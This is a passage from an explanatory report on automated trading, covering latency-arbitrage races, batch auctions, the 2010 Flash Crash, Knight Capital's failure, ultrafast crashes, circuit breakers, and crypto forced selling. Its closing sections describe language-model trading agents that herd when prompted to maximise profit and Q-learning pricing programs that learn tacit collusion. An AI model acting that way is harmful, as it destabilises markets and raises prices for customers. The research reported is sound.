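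A market maker with a stale offer usually loses the race to cancel it. If five firms watch the same news with identical equipment, the market maker's cancellation has a one-in-five chance of arriving before the other four firms' orders. With *N* firms, its chance of losing is (*N* − 1)/*N*, even though it has made no mistake and knows as much as its rivals. One message comes first only because the computer must put them in some order, even when they are practically simultaneous. Trading floors also had rules about who came first, but people could not apply them to the millionth of a second.

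A firm can improve its odds by getting faster, but only until the others do the same. In 2010 a company called Spread Networks finished a cable between New York and Chicago, laid in a nearly straight line at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon cut that to 8.5 milliseconds and made the cable obsolete. The firms would all have been better off if none of them had spent the money, but each had a reason to break any agreement not to.

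### What investors pay for the race

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, turned this contest into a model of the spread. They made market making as safe as they could. All news is public, and anyone who holds the share can sell it at its true value at no cost. With nothing else to fear, market makers should undercut each other until the spread is zero, so any spread that remains must come from sniping. In the model, the spread *s* settles where

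λ_invest · s/2 = λ_jump · Pr(J > s/2) · E(J − s/2 | J > s/2).

Here λ_invest is the rate at which investors arrive, each to buy or sell one share, λ_jump is the rate at which news moves the share's value, and *J* is the size of the jump. The left side is the amount investors pay. The right side is the value of the race, which is the rate of jumps, times the chance that a jump exceeds half the spread, times the average excess when it does. Smaller jumps do no harm because trading at the old price still isn't profitable.

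Suppose three investors trade each minute, and once a minute the value jumps by 2 cents. With a half-spread of 1 cent, as in the table above, investors pay 3 cents a minute and a snipe costs only 1 cent, so another firm can offer better prices and still make money. With a half-spread of a quarter of a cent, investors pay 0.75 cents a minute and a snipe costs 1.75. The two sides balance at half a cent, since 3 × 0.5 and 1 × (2 − 0.5) both come to 1.5 cents. (This ignores the minimum price steps that exchanges impose.)

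With five equally fast firms, the market maker collects 1.5 cents a minute from investors and loses four races in five, which costs 1.2 cents, so it keeps 0.3. Each of the four snipers wins a fifth of the races and also makes 0.3 cents, so no firm gains by switching roles. The equation has no term for speed, so if all five firms become ten times faster, each still wins one race in five and investors still pay half a cent a trade.

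In *Viewpoint*, a talk that restates the argument, Budish (2023) adds a second condition. New firms enter the race until their total spending on speed equals what investors pay. For example, if fast equipment costs each firm 0.3 cents a minute, there is room for five firms. If the price of the equipment halves, there is room for ten, and the spread stays the same. So cheaper technology, which would normally benefit customers, brings in more firms instead.

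Sniping also makes large trades expensive. A market maker who offers two shares instead of one loses twice as much when the offer goes stale, but only some investors want two. If only one investor a minute wants two, the half-spread on the second share must be 1 cent for the income from that investor to match the loss of 2 − 1 cents.

### A prize that competition didn't shrink

In this model, easy profits don't disappear as more people chase them, as economists usually expect them to. Budish and his co-authors tested this with data on two securities that follow the S&P 500 index of American shares, a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in New York. When one price jumps before the other, a fast firm can buy the cheaper security and sell the more expensive one.

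The median opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, according to the paper's earlier version, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013). Over the same years, the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. The number of opportunities rose and fell almost entirely with market volatility. Firms had become much faster at taking the profits without reducing the total available, which the paper estimates at around $75 million a year for this one pair.

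The opportunities arise because prices that normally move together diverge over very short periods. The two securities moved almost together over a minute, but in 2011 the correlation between their price changes was only about 0.1 over 10 milliseconds and under 0.01 over one millisecond. Distance explains some of this, since light needs roughly 4 milliseconds to travel between the two cities. But the short-run correlation stayed near zero even after the clocks were adjusted for the distance, and related shares such as Home Depot and Lowe's showed the same pattern. Each security has its own order book, and the exchanges have no mechanism that moves two books at once.

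That evidence covers a few well-chosen pairs and ends in 2011, so we can't infer from it how much of ordinary trading consists of races.

### Counting the losers in London

Races are hard to count because an order to snipe that arrives too late does not change the order book, so it does not appear in the usual market data. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) avoided this problem by using about 2.2 billion messages obtained by Britain's financial regulator. These were all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed orders, for the 350 largest companies on 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015.

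They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed, and the messages came too close together for the second to be a response to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process a message, and the fastest firms needed another 29 microseconds to react to the result, so a second message that followed sooner than that had to be a response to earlier news.

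The average share among the hundred largest companies had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Chance alone would have produced no more than about four. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the message that arrived first lost because small random delays inside the exchange let a later one overtake it. Races in an average share took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day, and 22 per cent of the trading volume in the hundred largest companies took place during races.

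Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. Someone trying to trade won about 90 per cent, and someone trying to cancel won the rest. An average race contained about three attempts to trade and only 0.4 attempts to cancel, so cancellations won roughly in proportion to their number. Most market makers were not really competing, so these results are not strong support for the claim that they lose. More than half the offers that racers took came from participants outside the top six.

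In the original model, market makers were fast firms, so the model had to be extended to cover the London pattern. A slow market maker loses every race. In the example above, it would collect 1.5 cents a minute from investors and lose all of it to the snipers, so it would break even. Slow and fast market makers can therefore quote the same spread, and the basic equation still holds.

Each race was worth about £2 on average. Together, the races came to roughly 0.005 per cent of the trading outside races, or about 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would cut the cost of liquidity by 17 per cent, and that around $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The $5 billion estimate is less certain than the 17 per cent because it extrapolates worldwide from nine weeks of trading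 in London.

Michael Lewis wrote in *Flash Boys* (2014) that "the market is rigged", while Bill Harts, a lobbyist for high-frequency traders, called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". Neither claim fits the London figures well. Latency arbitrage is common, but its effect on a household is too small to change retirement plans, though 17 per cent of trading costs matters to a large fund.

### The same old job at a lower price

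Defenders of fast trading say most of it is ordinary market making, done better than people did it. The evidence for this is good. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld, in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), studied what happened when the New York Stock Exchange automated the publication of its price quotes in 2003, which made trading by program easier. Spreads narrowed, especially for large companies. The programs' quotes also reflected new information sooner, so market makers lost less to better-informed traders.

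Menkveld followed a single large high-frequency firm in *High Frequency Trading and the New Market Makers* (2013). In four out of five of its trades, the firm had posted the offer and someone else had taken it. Like traditional market makers, it earned money on the spread and lost some on the shares it was left holding. Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues found in *Trading Fast and Slow* (2015) that when the Stockholm exchange sold faster connections, the buyers were mainly market makers. They used the extra speed to avoid trading at stale prices, and liquidity improved even for traders who had not paid for the upgrade.

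Budish and his co-authors do not dispute that trading has become cheaper since it went electronic. They claim only that spreads are wider than they need to be. The timing supports them to some extent. Most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, as computers replaced people and before firms were racing over microseconds. If so, investors gained from automation but little from the later contest over speed.

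The London data also show that fast firms differ in what they do. Two of the top six did a good deal of market making as well as sniping, while the other four took about five times as much liquidity in races as they provided. The Stockholm result fits the two market makers and the sniping model fits the other four, so it makes little sense to ask whether "high-frequency trading" as a whole is good for investors.

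Market making still has the same economic function, in that a firm stands ready to buy and sell and earns the spread. But by the test in this reference, the task has changed qualitatively. A person who was good at it in 1990 could not do it now by following the same advice, because setting a sensible price is no use if the firm can't withdraw it in time. The profitable strategies have changed too, since a firm can now profit from news that everybody has. People still do much of the important work, but as engineers and researchers who build the systems, and Aquilina and colleagues name skilled people as perhaps the most important investment in the race.

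For someone who judges what a company is worth and plans to hold its shares for years, trading is much the same task as before, but it costs less. This investor gains nothing from being 3 milliseconds faster, because companies publish earnings only once a quarter, usually when the market is closed.

### Going back to competition on price

If the race comes from handling messages one at a time, an exchange could instead hold frequent batch auctions, as Budish and colleagues propose. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then find the single price at which the number of shares people want to buy matches the number for sale. Everyone who trades pays or receives that price. Orders that don't trade stay for the next auction unless their owners cancel them.

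Batching makes small speed advantages much less valuable. Suppose one firm reacts a millisecond faster than another. Under the present design, that lead matters for every piece of news. If the exchange instead holds an auction every 100 milliseconds, both firms have time to respond to news that arrives early in the interval, and the faster one gains nothing. Its lead matters only for news that arrives in a one-millisecond window near the end, which is one hundredth of the interval.

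Some offers will still be stale when an auction closes, but the single price helps the sellers who made them. In the earlier example, a share has jumped from $10.00 to $10.02 while an offer to sell at $10.01 remains in the book, and several fast firms want to buy it. Being first doesn't help in an auction, so a firm that bids $10.01 will lose to one that bids $10.015, which will lose to a still higher bid. This competition pushes the price towards $10.02, and the slow seller receives close to the true value. The firms have to judge what the share is worth and bid accordingly, which is much nearer to what traders used to do.

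In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that batching would also make markets more stable, because continuous trading assumes that computers are infinitely fast. Regular pauses would give exchanges time to clear backlogs and programs time to check for errors before sending orders.

Speed bumps are a smaller reform, in which the exchange delays incoming orders by a fraction of a second. Delaying every message equally accomplishes nothing, because the messages still arrive in the same sequence, so some messages have to be exempt. IEX, an American exchange, delays messages by 350 microseconds but lets its own system update certain offers immediately when prices move elsewhere. Other exchanges have proposed delaying orders that take an offer but not requests to cancel one, which would give market makers a head start.

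The results have been mixed. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began to delay most incoming orders by a few milliseconds but exempted some market makers' messages. In *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), Haoming Chen and colleagues found that the delay protected market makers on Alpha, but trading became more costly across the Canadian market. A likely reason is that market makers could see a large order arrive on other exchanges and withdraw their Alpha offers before the rest of the order reached Alpha. A speed bump on one exchange can shift losses to the others.

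Rain and snow weaken the microwave signals between Chicago and New York, so the fastest firms temporarily lose their lead over those that use cables. Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov found in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (2020) that trading costs fell during these disruptions. This is good evidence that differences in speed are costly to investors, because the firms don't choose when it rains, but it doesn't show that any particular reform would work.

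Evidence on batching itself is harder to find. Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every few seconds for years, which shows that a large market can operate that way, but it switched to continuous trading in March 2020. The effect on trading costs is hard to isolate because the switch came in the same week that share prices around the world reached their pandemic low. Estimates of what investors would gain from batch auctions, including the 17 per cent, are still calculations rather than observed results.

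Exchanges may also have little reason to try batch auctions. American exchanges charge only about a hundredth of a cent per share on each side of a trade, but take in more than $1 billion a year from fast connections and data. In a model by Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim, the first exchange to adopt batch auctions would attract traders and make money, but its rivals could then copy it, and competition would eliminate the profits from both trading fees and speed. Foreseeing this, the exchanges may all prefer to keep things as they are. Budish thinks regulators might only need to push hard enough for one exchange to adopt batch auctions, rather than order every exchange to do so.

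### Forecasts against reflexes

Trading firms also compete on how well they forecast prices. XTX Markets, a London trading firm, is well known for relying on machine-learned forecasts instead of the quickest connections, and it has invested heavily in its own computing centres to produce them. A firm with better forecasts than its rivals can profit without being first, which is closer to the old skill of judging prices, although a program now does the judging.

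Forecasts could also protect a market maker. In the three-investor example, suppose that the market maker alone can predict half of the jumps and withdraw its offer before they happen. It then faces only one dangerous jump every two minutes and breaks even when 3h = 0.5 × (2 − h), where *h* is the half-spread in cents, so its break-even half-spread falls from 0.5 cents to about 0.29. But if all its rivals have the same forecast, they will try to buy as soon as the forecast changes, and the race will start then instead of when the news becomes public.

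The race already involved some forecasting in 2015. In the London data, the average profit for the largest companies' shares was 0.08 of a price step one millisecond after a race and 0.48 after ten seconds. The winner lost money in about a fifth of races when profit was measured over a second or less. So a sniper had to judge within microseconds whether the price would keep moving. A large model may be too slow for that, but a firm can run it beforehand and put a simple rule in the fast hardware.

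We don't know how far forecasting has displaced racing by 2026. Firms keep their methods secret, and we can't infer the source of their profits from their investment in computing. In 2023 Budish described the race as continuing, with margins in microseconds and even nanoseconds. He and his co-authors have published the code for their London study, so a regulator with access to an exchange's messages could repeat the analysis. If forecasting has shifted competition away from speed, races should now account for much less than the 22 per cent of trading volume they did in 2015.

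## Market crashes when programs react to one another

A race to trade first takes only a little money from each investor. Programs can do much more damage when they react to each other, because one program's selling lowers the price and the lower price makes others sell. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the main futures contract on American shares fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes and was almost back where it started within half an hour.

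### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and shares, gives the official account. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, with prices already unusually volatile, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is the Chicago futures contract that follows the S&P 500. The company used a program that aimed to sell, whatever the price, 9 per cent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute. For a similar sale in the past, the company had done part of the work by hand and used programs that also took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

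High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. They rarely hold anything for long, so they soon tried to resell. Because few others were buying, they sold largely to each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The CFTC and SEC staff compared this to a game of hot potato.

The passing back and forth raised the trading volume, and the fund company's program sold more when volume rose. A simplified model shows why that matters. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract that the program sells changes hands *R* times in all as buyers pass it on. If the program sells *S* contracts in one minute, the total volume is 10,000 + R·S, and the program sells 9 per cent of that in the next minute. Its sales settle at

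S = 900/(1 − 0.09R).

If nobody resells, *R* is 1 and the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. It sells about 1,640 if *R* is 5 and 9,000 if *R* is 10. Once *R* passes 11.1, sales keep growing every minute. The value of *R* that afternoon is unknown, and the model leaves out prices, but it shows how slightly faster reselling could turn a steady sale into an accelerating one.

Meanwhile buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28 the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of that morning's level. The Chicago exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to climb. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the rest while the price was recovering. Its selling therefore can't explain the crash without the buyers' withdrawal.

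The fall had already spread to shares, because arbitrage firms were buying cheap E-minis and selling shares or funds that hold shares. Many share-trading programs stopped automatically because prices had moved so far, and their owners then checked whether the data were wrong and how much risk they could take. This was sensible for each firm, but it left some shares with almost no buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of the orders came from small investors who had left instructions to sell if a price fell to a certain level. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

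### Fast traders who behaved as usual

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every E-mini trade made during regular share-trading hours on the day of the crash and the three days before, using data that identified the account behind each trade. Among the accounts that bought and sold all day but never held much, it classifies the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and nearly two hundred slower market makers together never held more than 1,500. But in the minutes before the crash, investors who wanted to sell and stay out of the market had about 30,000 more contracts to sell than other investors wanted to buy and hold.

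Judging by these numbers, market makers can absorb a few thousand contracts with little effect on the price, but after that the price has to fall until somebody else wants to buy. The price can fall this way without any bad news about the companies. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Huang and Wang in which market makers keep too little capacity for a sudden large sale, because it costs money to always be ready to trade.

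The 16 fast accounts reacted to price changes during the crash much as they had on the previous days. They tended to buy in the same second as the price rose and to switch to selling within about ten seconds. The slower market makers normally bought at first as the price fell, but their pattern changed during the crash. Shortly before trading paused, the fast accounts sold about 2,000 contracts as the price dropped steeply, while the slower ones kept what they had bought until trading resumed.

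Kirilenko and colleagues have described the fast traders' role differently in successive versions of their paper. In December 2010 they thought the traders had made the fall worse. In May 2014 they wrote that the traders hadn't caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of everyone else. In the final version they emphasise that the traders' behaviour didn't change. All three accounts can be true, since behaviour that does little harm when buyers and sellers are roughly in balance may deepen a fall when they aren't. If so, a regulator who had tested each program on an ordinary day would have found nothing wrong.

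The trigger is still disputed. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the fund company's trades, argue that the arbitrage between Chicago and New York may have broken down. American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing the E-mini that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, one firm's faulty software caused a disaster without any chain reaction. According to a 2013 SEC order, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, had written new code for its eight order-routing servers, but a technician failed to copy it to one of them. The new code used a switch that had once turned on a function Knight had stopped using years before, and the eighth server still had that function. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the switch turned on the old function. Knight had since moved the code that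 counted completed trades, so the server did not stop once it had filled a customer's order.

The faulty server handled 212 customer orders, and in 45 minutes Knight sent out millions of orders of its own and traded more than 397 million shares. It lost over $460 million. Staff had received 97 automated emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function there too. Investors had to rescue the firm within days.

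Knight's unusually expensive failure mainly shows that speed makes an ordinary mistake more costly. A machine repeated an error until somebody stopped it, and a proper check of the eighth server would have prevented it. No such check was possible before the 2010 Flash Crash, because the market could collapse even if each program worked as its owner intended. The Flash Crash is therefore better evidence that automation changed how failures happen.

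### Crashes shorter than a second

People had time to notice the crash of 2010 while it was happening. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) looked for crashes that end before anyone can notice them. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, they searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds, in which the price changed at least ten times in a row in the same direction. They found 18,520 of these moves, upward and downward in similar numbers. The ten stocks with the most moves all belonged to financial institutions.

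Johnson and colleagues based their claim of a change in kind on the sizes of the price moves. Among moves that lasted a second or more, the sizes fitted a power law, meaning that doubling the size of a move makes it rarer by the same factor, whatever the starting size. The fit broke down as they added crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and upward spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to see that her king is in checkmate. They concluded that people and machines set prices together on longer timescales but machines alone set them on shorter ones, and called this a transition to an "all-machine phase".

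To explain why an all-machine market should be more violent, they used a model of crowding. There are *N* traders who all watch the last *m* price movements, recorded only as up or down. A strategy is a rule that prescribes buying or selling after each possible sequence. Many rules are nearly the same, and the model counts 2^(m+1) that really differ. Each trader has a few of them and uses whichever has done best recently. The ratio that matters is

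η = 2^(m+1)/N,

the number of strategies per trader. If η is well below 1, many traders inevitably use the same strategy and buy or sell at the same moment. If it is above 1, they are spread thinly and their orders mostly cancel out.

The size of a price move depends on the imbalance between buyers and sellers. If a thousand people toss coins to decide, the typical imbalance is about √1,000, or 32. But if they form 16 groups and each group tosses one coin, it is about 250, because 60 or so people move at once. The traders in the model are less tightly bound than that. When strategies are scarce, the typical imbalance is at least

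σ ≈ N/√(3 · 2^(m+1)),

leaving out a tiny correction, and at most √2 times as much. When strategies are plentiful, it is about

σ ≈ √N · √(1 − N/2^(m+1)).

| Price movements watched (*m*) | Strategies | Typical imbalance with 1,001 traders | With 2,002 traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 144 to 204 | 288 to 408 |
| 12 | 8,192 | 30 | 39 |

Doubling the number of traders doubles the imbalance in the crowded market but increases it by less than a third in the diverse one. The formulas are unreliable near the boundary between the two markets, where the formula for the diverse market gives an imbalance of zero. Johnson and colleagues calculate that, in the model, adding traders whose strategies oppose the most popular ones could reduce the extreme moves to about a tenth of their size.

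The weak point in Johnson and colleagues' explanation is the link between speed and crowding. They argue that a program must be simple to act within a fraction of a second, so fast programs use little past information and have few strategies to choose from. *Time Matters* (Hanifan, Watson and colleagues, 2021) gives this some support. In its simulated markets, which accounted for each program's computing time, a crude rule that always offered a price one step better than the best in the order book could beat much more sophisticated programs. The paper also describes earlier laboratory markets in which very fast programs traded mainly with each other, and likens this to Johnson's transition. But Johnson's group did not count the strategies in use on any real exchange. Their price data also don't identify who traded, and they acknowledge that telling their explanation apart from others may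 require that information.

### Gaps in the order book

A simpler explanation is that sometimes there is almost nobody to trade with. If the best offer to buy a share is $100 and the next is $99, the price falls 1 per cent as soon as somebody sells more shares than the first buyer wants. This can happen whether or not the seller is a program, and without anybody reacting to the fall.

*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) tested this idea on 100 heavily traded American stocks in 2014 and 100 in 2021. Using essentially the same definition of an extreme move as Johnson's group, it found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. But 492 of the 2021 moves came on a single day, 28 January, and 444 of those were in American Airlines. At the time, small investors were buying certain stocks together to hurt professionals who had bet against them. Without that day, the 2021 total is 969.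 The comparison between the two years is still rough, because the samples have only 81 stocks in common.

The details of the moves fit the simpler explanation well. In many cases, a single jump in the best available price accounted for most of the move. The biggest jumps tended to come after little trading, whereas many programs selling together should produce a lot of trading. The spread usually widened before the move began. Most moves happened soon after the main session opened at 9:30 or after it closed at 4:00, when traders cancel many orders and the order book is thin. Henrichs and colleagues also found broadly similar patterns in data from 2007 and 2008, when people did more of the trading than in 2021.

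They conclude that a person or any kind of program can cause such a move by cancelling orders or placing a large one at a bad moment. In the 2007–2008 data, single large orders set off 60 per cent of the moves.

This evidence counts against the claim that extreme moves require a crowd of machines, but it doesn't rule out crowding. Many programs following the same rule might cancel their orders at once, emptying the book without unusual trading volume. Henrichs and colleagues did not have the full order book, so they could not see who cancelled what. Their earliest data also come from the middle of the period in which Johnson's group thought machines already dominated the shortest timescales. For now, thin order books explain when these moves happen and how they look from trade to trade. Crowding might explain why the books become thin. It could also explain the changed distribution of sizes,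 which Henrichs and colleagues did not test.

Whatever the cause, nobody can step in during a crash that lasts half a second. This changes how a market fails, though for most of these moves the change is small. A long-term investor who doesn't trade in that half-second may never know the crash happened.

### Circuit breakers

The five-second pause in May 2010 is the best-known success of a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading automatically. The Chicago exchange's version paused trading when a chain of standing sell orders was about to move the E-mini by more than 6 points, roughly half a per cent. During the pause, traders could place, change and cancel orders, but no orders were executed. The exchange then reopened with an auction at a single price, as it does every morning. This auction was in effect one round of the batch auctions that Budish and colleagues want for ordinary trading.

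Five seconds is hardly enough time for a person to think, so the pause probably worked by letting buy orders build up while nobody could sell into an empty order book. It is hard to be sure from one case, and buyers might have returned anyway at such low prices.

American exchanges first adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 per cent. Many large investors had used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling futures as prices fell. Falling prices therefore led to more selling before high-frequency trading existed, and people did much of that selling by hand. Faster trading has mainly left people less time to decide to stop. Under American rules, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. At 20 per cent, trading stops for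 the day. The 7 per cent halt occurred four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Individual stocks have their own price limits, which regulators introduced after the Flash Crash.

Trading halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held, partly because traders could not work out what a fund was worth while those shares were not trading. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt when the market fell 5 per cent and a closure for the day when it fell 7 per cent. The two limits were so close that investors had good reason to sell at the first sign of a fall, before trading stopped. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the scheme.

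Most of the price moves that Johnson's group counted are too small and too short to trigger these rules. A price limit also offers little protection in a case like Knight's, because a firm can lose heavily on millions of trades at nearly normal prices. The better safeguard in such a case is a limit inside the firm that cuts off its orders when its positions grow too large. The SEC already required brokers to have such controls in 2012, and it fined Knight $12 million because the firm's controls were inadequate.

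Speed bumps like the one at IEX are meant to make trading fairer rather than to stop crashes. Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, warns that nobody knows how they affect the market as a whole. He shows half a second of trading in shares of the oil company Suncor, during which reports of trades arrived late and in three bunches. In his interpretation, programs that relied on the late reports reacted to each bunch as if activity had suddenly increased, and the price changed sharply within milliseconds. This is one example, and the delays in it were accidental, so it shows how delays could cause harm but not how often they do.

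### Forced selling in cryptocurrencies

Cryptocurrency markets trade day and night, mostly without circuit breakers of this kind, and many exchanges sell customers' holdings automatically. A customer might put up $10 and borrow to take a $100 position in bitcoin. A 10 per cent fall would wipe out the $10, so the exchange's program sells the position a little before that. The sale lowers the price and brings the next customer closer to a forced sale.

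The arithmetic is like that of the fund company's program in 2010. If every 1 per cent fall forces enough selling to cause a further fall of 0.5 per cent, an initial fall of 1 per cent grows to 2 per cent in total. If the further fall is 0.9 per cent, the total is 10 per cent. If each fall causes another at least as large, the selling continues until the positions bought with borrowed money have been sold or new buyers arrive.

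On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Within a day, exchanges had closed more than $19 billion of positions taken with borrowed money, according to the data company CoinGlass, which had never recorded a larger total. Some exchanges also closed the positions of customers who were making money, because the customers who were losing could no longer pay them. A trader who had balanced one bet against another could be left with only the losing bet.

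These programs followed published rules, and anyone could have worked out beforehand that the rules would force many customers to sell at once. The programs didn't need to be intelligent or especially fast to do this, and they weren't. A lender in the 1920s also sold a customer's shares when the collateral ran short, but first telephoned to ask for more money and could choose to wait. Automating the sale removes both that choice and a delay that sometimes gave prices time to recover.

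### Traders built on language models

Trading programs that use language models could also cause crowding if thousands of investors get advice from a few models and all buy or sell at once. The models usually take seconds to answer, so any rush would probably unfold over minutes or hours, giving people and circuit breakers more time to respond than in the cases Johnson's group studied.

Two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, tested language models for herding in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They repeated a type of laboratory experiment that other researchers had run with people. Each participant receives a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier participants did and then decides whether to trade. Participants herd when they ignore their own hint and copy the others. The models relied on their own hints more than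 people had, which suggests that they might produce fewer bubbles. But when the instructions explicitly told them to maximise profit, the models could be led to herd when herding was profitable.

The result is reassuring about copying, but traders can also end up on the same side without copying each other. Participants in the experiment receive separate hints, whereas in a real market, a thousand agents built on one model may all read the same news and reach the same conclusion without observing each other. That is enough to cause crowding in Johnson's model. Memory length, *m*, is a poor guide to this danger because a language model can take in a lot of information and still lead all its users to the same trade.

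Even slight agreement matters when there are many traders. If each of *N* traders is equally likely to buy or sell one share, and the decisions of any two have a correlation of ρ, the typical imbalance is

√(N + N(N − 1)ρ).

For 1,001 independent traders, this is about 32 shares. A correlation of only 0.01 between them raises it to 105, and 0.1 raises it to 318. An experimenter who compared two agents at a time could easily dismiss a correlation of 0.01 as noise.

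Different instructions might lead such agents to trade differently. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market in which language models traded with one another. The models kept to their roles when told to act as value investors, trend followers or market makers. The same model can therefore supply several strategies, at least if its users ask for different ones. Lopez-Lira also points out that similar instructions could make many agents behave alike and destabilize the market. People may follow the programs too. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that traders on one online cryptocurrency market rushed to buy after a bot had bought. The researchers want regulators to protect the diversity of programs as well as check each one.

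The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same models and data could make markets move together more. The Bank of England said in April 2025 that AI might lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. Neither could point to a crash caused by language models. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI and lacked good data. To estimate ρ for real traders, a regulator would need to know at least which firms rely on which models and how often those firms trade in the same direction at the same time.

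## Pricing and trading programs that learn not to compete

In a crash, programs do damage by all trying to sell at once. Programs that set shop prices can cost customers money less visibly, if none of them undercuts the others. Economists call it collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level because each expects a price cut to bring retaliation. The competitive level here is the price at which no seller could make more money today by changing its own price alone. Sellers who agree to collude have formed a cartel, which is illegal in most countries. Collusion without an agreement is called tacit and is usually legal.

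### Why a price cut may not pay

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each makes a profit of 10 a day if both charge the competitive price, and 15 if both charge more. A station that cuts its price while the other's stays high takes most of the customers and makes 22 a day, until the other responds. Both then charge the competitive price for a while before raising their prices again.

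The station that cut its price gains 7 a day until its rival responds, then loses 5 a day during the price war. The price war therefore wipes out the gain if it lasts at least 1.4 times (7/5) as long as the rival took to respond. That is almost ten days if the rival took a week, but only 84 minutes if it took an hour.

Long price wars are hard for people to sustain because they also cost the retaliating station 5 a day. Its owner will be tempted to end the war early, and the other owner may count on that. People also misread each other's price cuts, which may only reflect a cheap delivery. Unless the owners talk, they have to guess their way to the same high price.

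Programs that check rivals' prices every few minutes can make it quick and easy to retaliate against price cuts. But speed alone doesn't raise prices, because two fast programs could just as easily undercut each other down to the competitive price and stay there. To keep prices high, a person or program still has to find the high price and return to it after a price war.

### Two sellers and a table of numbers

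Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could learn not to compete by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a method from 1989 in which a program keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after each decision. In their main experiment, two sellers chose from 15 possible prices. Each seller's table had a row for every pair of prices the two could have charged in the previous period and a column for every price it could charge now, for a total of 225 rows and 3,375 entries.

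The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging price *a* in situation *s*. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[π + δ·max Q(s′, a′)].

Here π is the profit just made, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the row for that situation. The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how far the new result shifts the old estimate. The discount factor δ, 0.95, makes later profits count slightly less.

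For example, suppose the entry for keeping the price high is 290. The program keeps the price high and makes 15, and the best entry in the next situation is 310. The bracket is 15 + 0.95 × 310 = 309.5, so the entry rises to about 293. Now suppose the program cuts its price instead and makes 22, but the rival then cuts too, leading to a situation whose best entry is 280. The bracket is only 22 + 0.95 × 280 = 288. The cut made more money that period, but over many repetitions its entry will end up lower than the entry for the high price, even though the code contains no explicit rule about punishment.

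A program also has to try prices that look bad, in case its estimates are wrong. In the main experiment, the chance that it picked a price at random in period *t* was e^(−0.000004t). That chance is 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and about 2 per cent after a million.

The programs knew nothing about demand and could not communicate except through their prices. They sold similar but not identical products that cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged about 1.93. Calvano and colleagues measured the result by

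Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

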